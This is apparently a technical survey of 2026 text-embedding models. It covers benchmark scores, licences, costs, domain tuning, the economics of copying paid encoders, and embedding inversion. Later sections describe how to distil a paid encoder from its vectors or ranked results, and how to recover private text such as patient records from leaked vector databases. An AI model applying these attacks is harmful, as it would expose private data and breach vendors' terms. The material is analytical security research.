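Formatting and test versions can differ between papers, which makes their scores harder to compare. *The Commercial Tax* (Sanchez and Dehnad, August 2026) removed much of this variation by running thirteen encoders through the same code. It used MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require more than one passage to answer. One asks for the famous bridge in the birth city of the composer of *Scanderbeg*. Answering it takes a passage that names Vivaldi as the composer, one that says he was born in Venice and one about the Rialto Bridge.

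The measure was Recall@5, the share of the needed passages among the first five results. An encoder that finds two of three needed passages scores 66.7% on that question. Each encoder searched 11,656 Wikipedia passages for 1,000 questions. The code compared every query with every passage, so errors from approximate search could not affect the ranking.

| Encoder | Maker | Access | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
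| Nemotron-3-Embed-8B | NVIDIA | Free, commercial use allowed | 69.79 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | NVIDIA | Free, no commercial use | 69.55 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | Google | Paid | 67.24 |
| Nemotron-3-Embed-1B | NVIDIA | Free, commercial use allowed | 64.32 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Embed-1B-v2 | NVIDIA | Free, commercial use allowed | 63.73 |
| Embed v4 | Cohere | Paid | 60.21 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | Alibaba | Free, commercial use allowed | 59.88 |
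| text-embedding-3-large | OpenAI | Paid | 59.48 |
| nv-embedqa-e5-v5 | NVIDIA | Paid | 57.69 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | Mixedbread AI | Free, commercial use allowed | 55.71 |
| text-embedding-3-small | OpenAI | Paid | 55.38 |
| BGE-M3 | Beijing Academy of AI | Free, commercial use allowed | 54.93 |
| voyage-3.5 | Voyage AI | Paid | 54.08 |

The "tax" in the title is the quality a business gave up by using only encoders it could lawfully deploy. Before July 2026, the best of these in the panel was Google's paid service, which trailed NV-Embed-v2 by 2.31 points on this test. The 95% confidence interval, 0.91 to 3.71, excludes zero. NV-Embed-v2, the strongest encoder, was already free to download, but its licence kept businesses from using it.

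NVIDIA released Nemotron-3-Embed-8B on 16 July 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use, and it scored 0.24 points above NV-Embed-v2. To check whether this lead was meaningful, Sanchez and Dehnad redrew the 1,000 questions at random, with repeats, 100,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from −0.94 to +1.43, which includes zero. The two encoders tied on 779 questions, and Nemotron did better on 112 and worse on 109. With 1,000 questions, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.7 points, so the result supports rough equality but can't rule out a gap of one point either way.

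The 2.31-point gap on MuSiQue may reflect that collection more than the encoders. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a second collection of multi-step questions, Google's service trailed NV-Embed-v2 by only 0.12 points, well within chance. Nemotron was again level with NV-Embed-v2, at −0.30 points, so a free, commercially usable encoder matched the best of this panel on both collections.

Formatting also had a large effect. Changing the instruction placed before each query raised Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B's score from 48.3 to 59.9, a gain larger than the gap between Gemini Embedding 001 and Embed v4. Sanchez and Dehnad tried several formats for some open encoders and kept the best, but tested each paid service only with its documented setting. They also initially indexed NV-Embed-v2's passages without titles, which lowered its score by about 2.5 points. After correcting the mistake, they concluded that Nemotron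 matched NV-Embed-v2 rather than beating it. They disclose that they are building retrieval systems to sell, and they have published their results for every question so that others can check the ranking.

The panel omits Gemini Embedding 2, Cohere's Embed 5 and Voyage 4, which are newer than the paid services it includes. It also uses a Qwen encoder that handles both images and text instead of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which specialises in text. The text specialist would probably have done better, because it scored within half a point of an 8-billion-weight Nemotron encoder on six retrieval tasks in *The Embedder's Dilemma*.

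### Licences that bar commercial use

NV-Embed-v2 carries a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. An NVIDIA representative explained on the model's discussion page that the company had trained it on non-commercial datasets. Sanchez and Dehnad think the main one was MS MARCO, whose terms limit it to non-commercial research. They checked three leading search systems that got their best MuSiQue results with NV-Embed-v2 and found no mention of the restriction in their papers or code repositories. A company that copied one of those designs could breach the licence without knowing it.

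Without Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, the best free encoder in the panel for a business that obeys licences would have been one of NVIDIA's smaller ones, about three points behind Google's service. A perfect copy of that service would have closed that gap. But a company willing to risk breaching a service's terms could instead have ignored NV-Embed-v2's licence and had a better encoder the same day. The 2024 copies have the same licensing problem, since their training texts also came from MS MARCO.

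Whether a company may use an open-weight model in a product depends on the model's licence. NVIDIA trained the Nemotron encoders without MS MARCO, which allowed it to license them for business use. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B and BGE-M3 have permissive licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT respectively.

### The newest paid services

*Embedding Models*, which Sarı published on the research site AIMultiple in October 2026, does include the newest services. It tested 25 encoders on 200 questions about 341,040 short passages, with 50 questions each on company finances, legal contracts, technical support and medical research. The table adds Sanchez and Dehnad's MuSiQue scores for the encoders in both tests, and it also includes Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, which Sarı did not test.

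| Encoder | Access | nDCG@10 (Sarı) | Cost to encode Sarı's test | Recall@5 on MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage 4 Large | Paid | 0.851 | $3.74 | – |
| Cohere Embed 5 Pro | Paid | 0.850 | $3.40 | – |
| Cohere Embed 5 Fast | Paid | 0.839 | $2.52 | – |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | Paid | 0.830 | $6.68 | – |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | Paid | 0.785 | $4.70 | 67.24 |
| Cohere Embed v4 | Paid | 0.772 | $3.72 | 60.21 |
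| PPLX Embed v1 4B | Free | 0.741 | $0.95 | – |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Paid | 0.704 | $3.91 | 59.48 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Paid | 0.657 | $0.60 | 55.38 |
| BGE-M3 | Free | 0.614 | $0.34 | 54.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Embed-8B | Free | – | – | 69.79 |

The best free encoder tested, from the search company Perplexity, scored 0.11 below the best paid one. With a gap that large, a copy of Voyage 4 Large would be much better than the free encoders, but the test may overstate the gap because its selection of free models was weak. Apart from Perplexity's two encoders, the free models were older ones such as BGE, E5 and GTE. The test did not include Qwen3-Embedding or any Nemotron model.

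The questions were also unusual. Language models drafted them from passages in the collection, and a staff member checked 40 of the 200. Sarı kept only questions for which BM25, a standard keyword search, did not return the answering passage in its first ten results. Ordinary users ask many questions that keyword search handles well, and encoders may differ less on those.

Missing relevance labels are a more serious problem. The only passages marked as relevant were the ones the questions came from, plus 25 that language models identified among BM25's top results. Of the distinct question–passage pairs that the 25 encoders put in their top tens, 87% had no label, and the scoring counted them as irrelevant. If an encoder ranks an unlabelled passage that answers the question just as well first and the labelled one second, its score for that question falls from 1 to 0.631, although the results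 are just as useful to the user. Nobody knows whether this lowered the scores of free or paid encoders more.

Small samples also make the ranking of the top encoders uncertain. Sarı found no significant difference between Voyage 4 Large and five other paid encoders, including Gemini Embedding 001, which scored 0.067 lower. The gap between free and paid encoders also varied by subject. In medicine, Perplexity's free encoder scored 0.954 and Voyage 4 Large scored 0.978. Since each subject counts equally in the overall score, the gap between the two on the other three subjects must have averaged about 0.14.

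A free encoder leads one comparison and paid encoders fill the top ten places in the other, but both rank the five encoders they share in the same order, with Gemini Embedding 001 first. Nemotron-3-Embed-8B beat Gemini on MuSiQue, and Voyage 4 Large beat it on Sarı's questions. The two tests use different measures, so those margins can't be used to rank Nemotron against Voyage. Testing both on the same documents would tell us more than either comparison does alone.

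The evidence is much clearer for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Free encoders scored above it in both tests, so even a perfect copy would now perform worse than a free encoder. *SABER-Math* (2026) adds a third test, of searches for mathematical material, in which the 4- and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen3-Embedding scored about 0.61 and OpenAI's encoder scored about 0.56.

A perfect copy of Voyage 4 Large or Cohere Embed 5 Pro might still improve on open encoders, but real copies are imperfect. If a copy of Voyage 4 Large lost 11% on unfamiliar material, as the 2024 copies did, it would score about 0.76 on Sarı's test, barely above the 0.741 of a free encoder that was not among the strongest available. A modern copier could probably do better, but the copy would have to be much better to be worth making as a replacement for the service.

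### Images and video

Free encoders for images and video improved quickly during 2026. They are usually tested on MMEB-v2, which has 78 tasks covering pictures, video clips and documents such as slides and PDFs. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen3-VL-Embedding set the best results on the original MMEB and on ViDoRe, a test of searching document pages. In August, engineers at Tencent published *WeMM-Embedding* (2026) along with the weights of three encoders. The largest, with 9 billion weights, scored 80.6 on MMEB-v2, and the one with 2 billion beat the previous best free encoder, which had 8 billion. EmbeddingGemma 2 scores 59.0 with 439 million weights, few enough to run on a phone.

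Paid encoders are harder to compare with open ones, because Google's paper on Gemini Embedding 2 does not use MMEB-v2. Shanbhogue and colleagues compared the model with other paid services and found it best overall on searches across pictures, captions and video. On document pages it scored 64.9, slightly below the 65.5 of Voyage's older multimodal encoder. They also tested it against free encoders on specialist pictures. Given a microscope image, Gemini Embedding 2 put the right text in its first five results 79.3% of the time, compared with 48.1% for the best free encoder. On fine art, its lead was only 67.7% to 65.2%.

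Those free rivals were CLIP, ALIGN, SigLIP 2 and TIPS, which encode pictures and text in separate networks. Qwen3-VL-Embedding starts from a language model that reads both, which generally gives better results on mixed material. Google's comparison, like Sarı's, therefore leaves out the strongest free encoders. It shows that the paid service has a large lead over the kind of encoder researchers were copying in 2022, but it doesn't measure the lead over the best ones people can download now.

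### Renting and owning

Paid embeddings are cheap. The rates that Sanchez and Dehnad collected in July 2026 run from $0.02 per million tokens for OpenAI's small encoder to $0.15 for Gemini Embedding 001. At those rates, encoding 10 gigabytes of text once costs between $46 and $346, and a terabyte costs roughly $5,200 to $39,300. Some providers give discounts to customers who can wait, and OpenAI charges half price for batch jobs. The customer pays again whenever it re-encodes the collection, for instance after changing how it splits documents into passages.

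A company that runs a free encoder itself pays no fee per token, but it needs a machine. Sanchez and Dehnad price one at $4,699, though they chose it to run a language model as well, so a company that needs only an encoder could spend less. At OpenAI's rate for its large encoder, $4,699 would cover encoding 10 gigabytes about sixteen times. Paying per token is therefore cheaper for a small collection that seldom changes, even before counting electricity and the time spent maintaining the machine. Buying a machine makes more sense for a large collection that changes often.

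A company can also rent an open encoder from a hosting firm, as Sarı did, but this isn't always the better bargain. Encoding the test collection cost $0.95 with Perplexity's larger encoder and $0.62 with Voyage 4 Lite, a paid model that also scored higher (0.793 against 0.741).

Apart from price, owning the weights has the advantage that the model stays the same, whereas a provider can change a hosted model without renaming it. When Sanchez and Dehnad retested text-embedding-3-large, its Recall@5 had fallen by 0.54 points. The drop is small, and they can't say what caused it, but someone with the weights on disk can rule out a change in the model. A free encoder gives the same stability without the cost of copying a paid one.

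## Encoders tuned on private data

Companies often train an encoder further on material from one field, a step called domain tuning, and keep the result private. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, had Voyage AI tune one on more than 20 billion tokens of American case law. GitHub and Cursor, a code editor company, built encoders for code search. A free encoder can outperform OpenAI's general model and still fall short of these, because its developers never saw the questions that Harvey's legal researchers wrote or the searches that Cursor recorded. If any encoder is still worth copying for its search quality, it is most likely one of these.

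### How engineers tune an encoder

Tuning continues a finished encoder's contrastive training on matched pairs from the domain. A company with users can get these pairs from its logs. Cursor's coding agent searches and opens files until it finds the right code. According to ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025), a summary of a post by Cursor, a language model then reads the session record and ranks content by how much it would have helped at each step. Cursor trains its encoder to score content in the same order. Harvey instead had experts collect sample questions and mark the relevant cases.

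Anyone without users or experts to supply questions can have a language model write them. Gao (2025), in *Enhancing Legal Research with Domain-Adapted Semantic Search*, did this for Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes American court opinions. Gao split the opinions from about 1,000 sampled records into passages of at most 480 tokens, and GPT-4o wrote one question that each passage answers and one that it doesn't. Training on 2,828 of these sets took three minutes on one GPU. Afterwards the encoder placed the right question closer to the passage than the wrong one 99.8% of the time, up from 96.3%. The test was very easy, though. In the example Gao gave GPT-4o, the right question is about self-defence and the wrong one is about bankruptcy. A score on such pairs can't show how well the encoder searches millions of similar opinions.

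Engineers find harder negatives by searching the collection with an existing encoder and keeping high-ranking passages other than the known correct one. Some of those passages are also correct, and training on them as negatives would teach the encoder to push right answers away from the question. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, therefore skipped the top few results for each question and removed near-copies of the correct passage.

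They then minimised the usual InfoNCE loss, with these hard negatives competing alongside the rest of the batch. For the i-th question it equals

$$\ell_i = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{d\in N_i} e^{(\cos(q_i,d)-\cos(q_i,p_i))/\tau}\Big)$$

Here pᵢ is the passage that answers question qᵢ, and Nᵢ contains the other B − 1 answers and all the hard negatives in the batch. With 256 questions and seven hard negatives for each, the encoder has to pick the right passage out of 2,048.

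In a sample of their data, the cosine similarity between a question and its own passage averaged 0.687, compared with 0.474 for its hard negatives. The hard negatives were close enough to leave some error for training to reduce.

Saka (2026), in *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny*, measured how the choice of training negatives affects a legal encoder with 0.6 billion weights. The encoder was tested on MLEB, a public set of legal search tasks scored by nDCG@10 on a 0–100 scale. It scored 66.5 when the only negatives were other answers in the batch, 68.8 with random extra passages and 71.5 with ordinary hard negatives. It scored 75.1 when Saka chose passages that a lawyer might confuse with the answer, such as ones from another jurisdiction that use the same terms or ones written before the law changed.

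### Adapting an encoder to Greek

Kirouane and Petrocheilos, of Sophea AI in Athens, ran the most detailed recent test of domain tuning. They started from NVIDIA's free Nemotron-3-Embed-1B, which does not list Modern Greek as a supported language. Their training set held 65,773 questions on energy, law, finance, medicine and general subjects. Language models wrote about three questions per passage after seeing examples of real users' questions. Each question's source passage served as its correct answer, with no human relevance labels. Greek passages use so many tokens that the common limit of 512 would have cut off 87% of the training pairs, so the researchers raised it to 4,096. Training fitted on one GPU.

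They compared the result with the unadapted Nemotron, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and BM25 keyword search. The table shows nDCG@10. The average covers 5,830 questions from the first three subjects and a mixed set, while medicine and Wikipedia had their own collections.

| Test | Nemotron 1B, unadapted | Nemotron 1B, tuned | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.345 | 0.794 | 0.751 | 0.580 |
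| Law | 0.526 | 0.950 | 0.884 | 0.910 |
| Finance | 0.194 | 0.722 | 0.625 | 0.490 |
| Average | 0.362 | 0.835 | 0.757 | 0.680 |
| Medicine | 0.159 | 0.687 | 0.660 | 0.594 |
| Greek Wikipedia | 0.165 | 0.564 | 0.644 | 0.650 |

Tuning raised the average from 0.362 to 0.835, but this overstates its value, because nobody would have searched Greek documents with the unadapted Nemotron. The tuned encoder beat BM25, the best free alternative, by about 0.08 overall and by 0.027 in medicine, where the confidence interval touches zero. On Wikipedia, which it hadn't trained on, it lost to both BM25 and the untuned Qwen encoder. It still beat the unadapted Nemotron there by 0.399, so it had learned Greek in general, but it beat keyword search only in the subjects it had trained on.

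Kirouane and Petrocheilos also warn that questions written by a language model reuse words from the passage, which makes the test easier than real use. When they checked real users' questions, the encoder's lead over BM25 shrank to roughly 0.04. They describe this as an internal observation and do not say how many questions they checked. They have published the encoder, so there is no need to steal it, but they have not released the training set.

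### Vendors' claims and outside tests

The best evidence outside Greek comes from law, though a vendor runs the main benchmark. Butler, Butler and Malec (2025), in *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)*, compared 21 encoders on ten datasets of cases, contracts and regulations. Their company, Isaacus, sells the encoder that came first. In the table, the 2026 scores come from Saka's paper and the model's page on Hugging Face, *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny*. They are lower than the 2025 scores, probably because the benchmark has grown. Saka reports results on twelve datasets, including two added since 2025 that were the hardest for Saka's encoder.

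| Encoder | Type | MLEB, October 2025 | MLEB, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder (Isaacus) | Paid, tuned for law | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Voyage 4 Large | Paid, general | – | 81.1 |
| Voyage 3 Large | Paid, general | 85.7 | – |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Free, general | 83.0 | 75.9 |
| voyage-law-2 | Paid, tuned for law | 79.6 | – |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Paid, general | 78.9 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Free, general | 77.1 | 69.9 |
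| GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny | Free, tuned for law | – | 75.1 or 78.3 |

Kanon 2 scored 3 points higher than the best free encoder in 2025, and 6 points higher on the harder version of the benchmark. Voyage 4 Large, a general model, trails Kanon 2 by less than a point. Butler and colleagues attribute the strength of Voyage's general models partly to legal training, so a "general" model may just be one tuned for several fields at once.

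The older specialist, voyage-law-2, has fared worse. Vercel's *Voyage Law 2* page lists it as 6% ahead of OpenAI's encoder on eight legal datasets. On MLEB, which a competitor runs, the lead was 0.9%, and the free Qwen3-Embedding-8B beat voyage-law-2 by more than 3 points. Saka's paper lists voyage-law-2 at 79.6 and OpenAI at 70.8, but the table may mix two versions of the test, because 79.6 is also voyage-law-2's score on the 2025 version.

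Saka's own encoder scores 75.1 in the paper, just below the untuned Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and 78.3 on the model page, above it. By either score, the tuned encoder, with 0.6 billion weights, performs about as well in law as an untuned one 13 times its size. Wizwand's *Legal Retrieval on PD Dataset (test)* page lists a legal test that also compares a smaller tuned encoder with a larger untuned one. Tuning the older e5-large-v2 raised the share of relevant passages found in the top five results from 28.3% to 35.4%, but the untuned Qwen3-Embedding-8B found 37.4%.

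Harvey's claim is harder to check because the company used its own test. It reports that its custom encoder cut irrelevant material in the top results by nearly 25% compared with the next best encoders, such as Google's text-embedding-004 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Free encoders have since overtaken the OpenAI model. In a later post, *BigLaw Bench Retrieval*, Harvey claims to find up to 30% more relevant content than rivals, but that figure is for its whole search system, of which the encoder is one part.

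In finance, Plushcap's *Domain-Specific Embeddings*, a summary of a Voyage AI post, reports that voyage-finance-2 beat OpenAI by an average of 7% and Cohere by 12% on 11 datasets. Little evidence comes from outside Voyage AI, and it suggests that general models do better. Saad, Cretì and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Embedding Models for ESG Data*, tested fourteen free and paid encoders on questions about companies' environmental, social and governance records, and encoders based on Qwen3 did best overall. GPT-4.1 wrote both the questions and the documents, which a specialist then reviewed, so the test may be easier than searching real company reports.

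The figures GitHub and Cursor report for their code encoders don't include a comparison with a free encoder, which is the one that matters to a copier. GitHub reports that its new Copilot encoder averaged 0.498 over several code-search tests, up from 0.362 for its previous encoder. Cursor reports that its agent answered questions about code 12.5% more accurately with its encoder than with text-matching tools alone. In a live trial, programmers kept 0.3% more of the agent's code when it had the encoder than when it didn't, or 2.6% more in projects with at least 1,000 files. Nobody outside Cursor can tell from this trial how much of the benefit a free encoder would have provided.

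### What a copy would capture

Someone who copies a tuned encoder never receives the private questions, logs or expert judgements it was tuned on, but its vectors still carry part of what it learned from them. For example, lawyers' judgements might teach an encoder to place two contract clauses far apart because they have opposite legal effects, even though they use almost the same words. A copier who submits both clauses gets both vectors, and the copy learns to separate the clauses without the lawyers' judgements.

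The copier learns how the encoder handles only the kinds of text it submits, which is probably why the 2024 copies, trained on web material, did worse on other text. Court opinions are easy to collect because Free Law Project publishes them, but a bank's internal documents are not. Similarly, if an encoder has learned how lawyers phrase their searches, the copier can learn this only by submitting searches phrased that way.

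No published experiment appears to have copied a domain-tuned text encoder, so it is unknown how much of the tuning a copy would keep. Before tuning, Saka trained the small encoder to imitate a larger one. It kept 94.2% of the larger model's performance on general tests but scored only 52.3 on the legal benchmark MLEB, against 48.9 with no training at all. Saka doesn't give the larger model's legal score, so it is unclear whether the imitation lost legal knowledge or the larger model had little to begin with.

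Copying an encoder also requires access to its vectors. Voyage AI sells its law, finance and code encoders through the same kind of service as its general ones, so any customer can collect their vectors. Harvey, Cursor and GitHub instead build their encoders into products. For search in Cursor's editor, according to its *Semantic & agentic search*, the company splits a customer's code into chunks, stores their embeddings, compares each search with those embeddings and returns the matching code.

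Ranked results carry much less information than vectors. A ranked list of ten documents chosen from a million can take about 10⁶⁰ forms, so it holds at most about 200 bits. A vector of 1,024 numbers stored at 32 bits each takes 32,768 bits. Many of those bits carry little information, but the difference is still very large. With enough searches, a copier could treat the top result for each search as the right answer and the lower ones as negatives, then train on them with the contrastive loss. The copy would then imitate the whole search product, including any keyword matching and re-sorting.

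### Tuning an open encoder on synthetic questions

Copying a paid encoder takes nearly the same materials as tuning an open one. Either way, the developer collects texts from the field, has a language model write questions about them and trains an encoder on a GPU. Someone copying gets the target vectors from the paid service, while someone tuning treats each question's source passage as the right answer and finds the negatives with a free encoder.

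*Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes SYNTRA, a system that automates most of this work. It starts from a few matched pairs and a collection of unlabelled documents. A language model infers what counts as relevant, writes trial questions, criticises them and revises its own instructions. On financial questions, the first trial questions summarised documents instead of asking what an investor might ask, and the revised instructions corrected this. The model then uses the final instructions to write questions and label passages in bulk. The researchers ran a 30-billion-weight model on four consumer GPUs and estimate that a person spent no more than ten minutes setting up each task.

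The encoders improved in all 23 comparisons, including by 32.4% on a set of legal cases. A weak baseline inflates those gains. It was a language model with 0.6 billion weights that the researchers had trained only on MS MARCO. They also report gains from tuning BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which are closer to what a company would choose. On the financial and nutrition tasks, encoders trained with the first instructions did worse than the baseline, and revising the instructions raised their scores by 23.1% and 45.0%. Cheap tuning can therefore make an encoder worse, and a developer without test questions wouldn't notice.

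Synthetic questions can replace real ones in some settings. Lyu and colleagues trained one encoder on searches that people had typed into Bing and another on synthetic questions about the same 10,000 documents. The second encoder had a slightly higher average score on BEIR, 42.9 against 42.2. But BEIR tests general search, and its questions don't come from the users of any one company.

Real users' questions in the Greek study averaged about 176 characters, and roughly a quarter looked up an exact identifier such as a decision number. Questions that a language model wrote without guidance averaged 68 characters. Giving the language model examples of real questions raised the gain from a second model that re-sorts search results from 0.040 to 0.081. A company can therefore get part of the value of its logs from a small sample of them. But example questions lack other information in the logs,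 such as which document a user kept after rejecting nine others.

Saka's results suggest that human judgement is valuable in law. Lawyers prepared 150,000 of its 3.4 million training pairs, or 4.4%. Removing them cut the model's MLEB score from 75.1 to 66.9, below the 69.9 of the free, untuned Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Some of those pairs came from bar exams, as does one MLEB dataset, although Saka took its training questions from other jurisdictions and periods. The result comes from a single company testing its own model, but it fits the view that expert data is the scarce input.

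### A legal-search firm

Suppose a firm sells vectors from an encoder that scores 82 on a legal test, and the best free encoder scores 76. Kanon 2 had the same 6-point lead over Qwen3-Embedding-8B in 2026. A competitor collects a million passages of 356 tokens, the average length in Saka's training data, and has a language model write a million 30-token questions. At $0.12 per million tokens, Vercel's listed price for voyage-law-2, the firm's vectors for all this text cost about $46. Copying the firm's encoder therefore costs about the same as tuning a free one, so the competitor's choice depends on which gives better quality.

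Let r be the share of the original's score that the copy loses, and g the number of points that tuning adds to the free encoder. Copying gives the better encoder when

$$82(1-r) > 76 + g$$

| Copy's loss | Copy's score | Tuning gain that would match it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 6.0 points |
| 4% | 78.7 | 2.7 points |
| 7.3% | 76.0 | None needed |
| 11% | 73.0 | The untuned encoder already wins |

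The copy of OpenAI's encoder lost 4% on material like its training texts, and both 2024 copies lost about 11% on other material. A copier with the right legal texts might therefore reach 78.7. In the Greek study, a tuned encoder with a billion weights beat the untuned Qwen3-Embedding-8B by 4 points in law, which gives a rough idea of what tuning might add. If half of that gain remained with real users, as half of the lead over BM25 did, tuning would add about 2 points. The copy would then score less than a point above the tuned encoder, which is well within the error of these guesses.

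Copying has a clearer advantage if the firm's margin comes from years of lawyers' choices that synthetic questions can't reproduce, and if the competitor knows how lawyers phrase their searches. Tuning is better if the margin comes from reading more public law, which the competitor can read too. The competitor could also imitate a free encoder before tuning, without breaching anyone's terms. Saka's encoder scored 9.2 points higher when it imitated a larger model before tuning than when Saka only tuned it. If the firm returns documents instead of vectors, tuning is the only practical choice unless the competitor is willing to learn from ranked lists.

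### Whether tuned encoders keep their lead

Tuned encoders seem to be the main commercially valuable target left for copiers, because their advantage comes from data that developers of free models can't buy. Noxtua, for example, offers a version of Voyage AI's multilingual model trained further on a proprietary collection of German and European law. Harvey plans encoders for individual firms, and no public benchmark will show whether a free model matches those.

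General models are catching up with specialist ones in fields where the documents are public. Voyage 4 Large nearly matches the best legal specialist, and Voyage has not replaced its own law model, voyage-law-2, which went on sale in April 2024. Cohere's *Embed 5* announcement of 30 September 2026 promoted a general encoder partly on its lead in financial search, as measured by the company's own tests. Someone who wants better legal or financial search can rent one of these models or tune a free one, so a stolen specialist model may be obsolete within two years.

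Some products also depend less on encoders than they did. In the Cursor forum thread *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, a user asked why the agent never seemed to use its encoder. The reply was that the agent now relies mainly on text matching and reading files, especially with newer models, but that the index still helps. The user's project had about 250 files, and Cursor had measured its largest gains from semantic search in projects at least four times that size.

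Encoders trained on how a company's own customers search seem most likely to stay ahead of open ones. Those customers usually receive documents or answers rather than embeddings, so the most valuable encoders are also the hardest to copy by querying them, though an insider with access to the weights could copy them directly.

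## Recovering text from stored vectors

A company that searches its own files usually keeps their embeddings in a vector database, often on another firm's servers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes hosted services that receive only the customer's vectors and never the text. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) reports that such platforms present this as safe and encourage customers to upload private data. However, embedding inversion, which recovers text from its vectors, works well enough on short texts that a leaked vector database exposes private information.

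To test a guess about the text behind a stolen vector, a thief needs the encoder that produced it, not a better one. For example, they could embed "the patient has diabetes" and compare the result with the stolen vector. If the guess is correct, the original encoder gives a cosine of 1, however badly it scores on MTEB. The best encoder on the leaderboard has its own embedding space, so comparing its vector with the stolen one would give a meaningless number.

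Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used hospital records to measure how much having the right encoder matters. They compared each record's vector with the vectors of 2,673 disease descriptions and checked whether any of the ten nearest descriptions applied to the patient. When the same encoder had produced both sets of vectors, at least one description applied for 76% to 100% of records, depending on the encoder. When the vectors came from two encoders with different backbones, the figure was 3% to 20%. A thief with the right encoder can therefore learn a good deal about patients without reconstructing the text of their records.

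### Guessing, embedding and correcting

Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that a thief who can query the right encoder can often recover the exact words. They treat inversion as a search for the text whose embedding lies closest to the stolen vector e, where φ is the encoder:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x}\ \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

Nobody can try every possible text, so Vec2Text trains a network on millions of passages and their embeddings to guess a text from its vector. A second network then corrects the guess. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which replicated Vec2Text, lists four inputs to this second network: the stolen vector, the vector of the current guess, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. The network writes a new guess, the encoder embeds it, and the cycle repeats.

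Vec2Text's initial guess was never exactly right on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with the open encoder GTR-base. After 50 rounds of correction, keeping several candidate texts at each round, it recovered 92% of the passages word for word. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 60.9% of web passages of about 32 tokens. In a test on clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, with invented patient names, it recovered 89% of the full names. An attacker would need five million training vectors from OpenAI, which cost about $35 at 2023 prices.

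Newer encoders are no safer. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* reports the same attack on 800 health-related requests and 800 requests about general subjects, each 60 to 80 characters long. The attack recovered 47.4% of the health requests exactly from text-embedding-3-small, 31.6% from Mistral's paid encoder and 14.8% from GTR-base. For the general requests, the figures were 24.5%, 18.5% and 11.1%. The health requests were prompts that people had written for chatbots, many with stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", so the results are weak evidence about real medical records.

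These rates probably understate how much text a patient attacker could recover. The 2026 test allowed five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate text at a time. In the 2023 test on text-embedding-ada-002, keeping several candidates raised exact recovery from 14.8% to 60.9%, with 50 rounds in both cases.

### A surrogate trained on leaked pairs

Vec2Text needs to query the victim's encoder. Huang and colleagues considered a thief who cannot query it and does not know which encoder it is, but has 8,000 documents and their vectors, as could happen if part of a database leaked with its text. They trained a surrogate on those pairs. It is a copy in the sense used so far, except that its training data came from a leak instead of queries.

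The surrogate starts as a free encoder, GTR-base by default, whose weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only an adapter, a single linear layer that converts the free encoder's vectors into imitations of the victim's. For a batch of N documents, let P hold the victim's vectors and S the surrogate's, one per row, and let Q_P and Q_S be the N × N tables of cosines between every pair of documents. The loss that makes the surrogate imitate the victim is

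$$L = \text{MSE}(P, S) + \frac{1}{N^2}\,\|Q_P - Q_S\|_F^2$$

The MSE term is the average squared difference between matching entries, and it pulls each surrogate vector towards the victim's vector for the same document. The other term sums the squared differences between the two tables of cosines, so that documents close together in the victim's space are also close together in the surrogate's. Another network learns to distinguish surrogate vectors from real ones, and the surrogate is trained to produce vectors that this network classifies as real.

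Once the surrogate works, the thief can run public text through it to make as many text–vector pairs as they like. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model on these pairs and the leaked ones to turn vectors into text, then applied it to other vectors from the victim. For comparison, they trained the same language model on the 8,000 leaked pairs alone, which they called a "direct attack".

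They scored the results with Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. For "the patient has type two diabetes" and "the patient has severe diabetes", the shared sequence is "the patient has diabetes". That is four of the six words in the first text and four of the five in the second, which gives a score of 73 out of 100. Unrelated texts don't score zero, because they share common words. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, got scores between 7 and 12 when they fed random vectors to their inversion model.

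The table shows the results for text-embedding-ada-002. The relevance column gives ChatGPT's rating, from 0 to 1, of how closely each reconstruction relates to the original text.

| Collection | Rouge-L, direct | Rouge-L, surrogate | Relevance, direct | Relevance, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (Wikipedia questions and answers) | 14.3 | 22.3 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 11.3 | 19.9 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
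| AG News (news articles) | 6.1 | 12.7 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The surrogate beat the direct attack in every case, by 55% to 107% on Rouge-L, but the reconstructions were still rough. Both methods did worst on news articles, which had the longest sentences.

The surrogate worked better when more pairs leaked. Huang and colleagues compared it with an ideal attack that used the victim's real encoder instead. The surrogate achieved about half of the ideal attack's score with 2,000 leaked pairs and more than 70% with 8,000. With 16,000, it matched the ideal attack.

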